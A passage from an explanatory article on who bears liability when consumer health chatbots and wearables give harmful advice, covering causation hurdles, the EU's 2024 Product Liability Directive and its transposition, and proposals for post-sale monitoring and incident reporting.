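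Causation is harder to prove. The man would usually have to show that the product more likely than not caused his injury. Suppose there was a 70% chance he would have called his doctor without the reassurance, an 80% chance the doctor would then have recognised the problem, and a 50% chance treatment would have prevented the heart attack. His chance of avoiding it would have been 28% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5), below the 50% he would have to exceed.

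If 100 men had the same experience, the reassurance would have caused about 28 heart attacks, yet every man could lose in court. Some US states allow compensation for a lost chance of recovery, but mainly in cases against doctors and hospitals.

The evidence may also disappear, because the company may have replaced the model several times by the time the man sues. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the wide swings in Fowler's grades, even though he reported them within weeks of the product's launch. A screenshot would preserve the chatbot's words, but the man would also need to know which version produced them and what data it had received.

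### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, removes some of these obstacles. It counts software as a product and entitles people injured by a defective product to compensation without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Injury can include medically recognised psychological harm. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, so older watches generally remain under the previous rules.

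| Obstacle for the injured user | Rule in the directive |
|---|---|
| The terms of use exclude liability | The exclusion has no effect |
| The company holds the evidence | A court can order disclosure if the claim is plausible, and presumes a defect if the company fails to comply |
| The technology is too complex to explain | A court presumes a defect or causal link if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely |
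| An update caused the defect | The company remains responsible for updates within its control |

The company can rebut the presumptions. It is also responsible if it fails to supply an update needed for safety, but it can defend itself by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

The directive would help the man obtain the chatbot's logs, but he might still be unable to prove causation, because a 28% chance is hard to present as "likely". A court could also reduce his compensation if it found him at fault for ignoring chest pain. The directive wouldn't help customers like those suing Oura, since it doesn't compensate people for a disappointing product that caused no other damage.

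Whether bad advice counts as a defect is uncertain. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information too. The user could reply that the case differs from a printed mistake because the software itself produced the dangerous answer.

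All 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. In June, about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

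Delay matters because individuals generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria acts, an injured Austrian would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers also disagree about whether to revive separate liability rules for AI.

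### Proposals for monitoring after sale

Companies could start by publishing a short validation summary for each output that users might mistake for a clinical result. It would describe the participants and the errors, and name the software version tested so that users could tell whether an update had made the results out of date. Companies that have already done a proper study could publish this cheaply.

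Kaplan and colleagues recommend that researchers ask participants directly about adverse effects. Companies could likewise ask 10,000 randomly chosen users every three months whether an output had led them to delay care or change a medicine. This would give regulators a rate, which voluntary complaints can't provide. The survey would still miss people who had died, stopped using the product or never realised that an output had misled them.

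Liu and Liu propose more demanding rules for health chatbots. Users, caregivers and clinicians would have a standard way to report dangerous answers, and companies would publish the number of events by severity. In their example of a mental-health chatbot for young people, the company would respond to a critical event by suspending the feature within 24 hours where technically feasible, while keeping crisis resources available.

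They would also require documented internal checks for minor updates and would suggest independent reassessment after major ones, such as a new model or a new connection to health data. Companies would keep change logs so that investigators could identify the version involved. This would give the man with the wristband some of the evidence he needed.

Liu and Liu would divide responsibility according to what each company controls. The developer of the underlying model would answer for its basic safety, and the company that built the health coach would answer for its warnings, interface and safeguards. They also propose compensation through insurance or a no-fault scheme, which could help people who can't prove causation. They acknowledge that several of these ideas are untested, and that the money and staff needed for audits and monitoring are unevenly distributed.

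The cost of mandatory reporting and independent testing is a serious objection, especially for small companies. Reporting every complaint would also produce a lot of useless data. If 1% of American smartwatch owners reported a bad sleep score each year, the FDA would receive about a million extra reports, roughly half as many as it now receives for all medical devices. Regulators could avoid most of that burden by requiring reports only for serious harm and independent tests only for outputs such as blood pressure and advice on urgent symptoms, and by exempting step counters from both requirements.

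Another objection is that strict rules could deprive people of a tool that is better than what they have. ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, wants the FDA to compare AI with the care a patient would realistically get (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). In some areas, patients wait several months or get no care at all. The comparison is fair, but it requires data on what happens to users, which is a reason to monitor these products after sale.

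Liability could also make the advice worse. A company that fears lawsuits over missed emergencies, but pays nothing for needless visits, has an incentive to send more people to hospital. Chatbots in the triage tests already tended to exaggerate urgency. Regulators would need to count unnecessary emergency visits as well as delayed diagnoses, or companies could reduce their recorded harm while patients and clinics pay for the extra visits.
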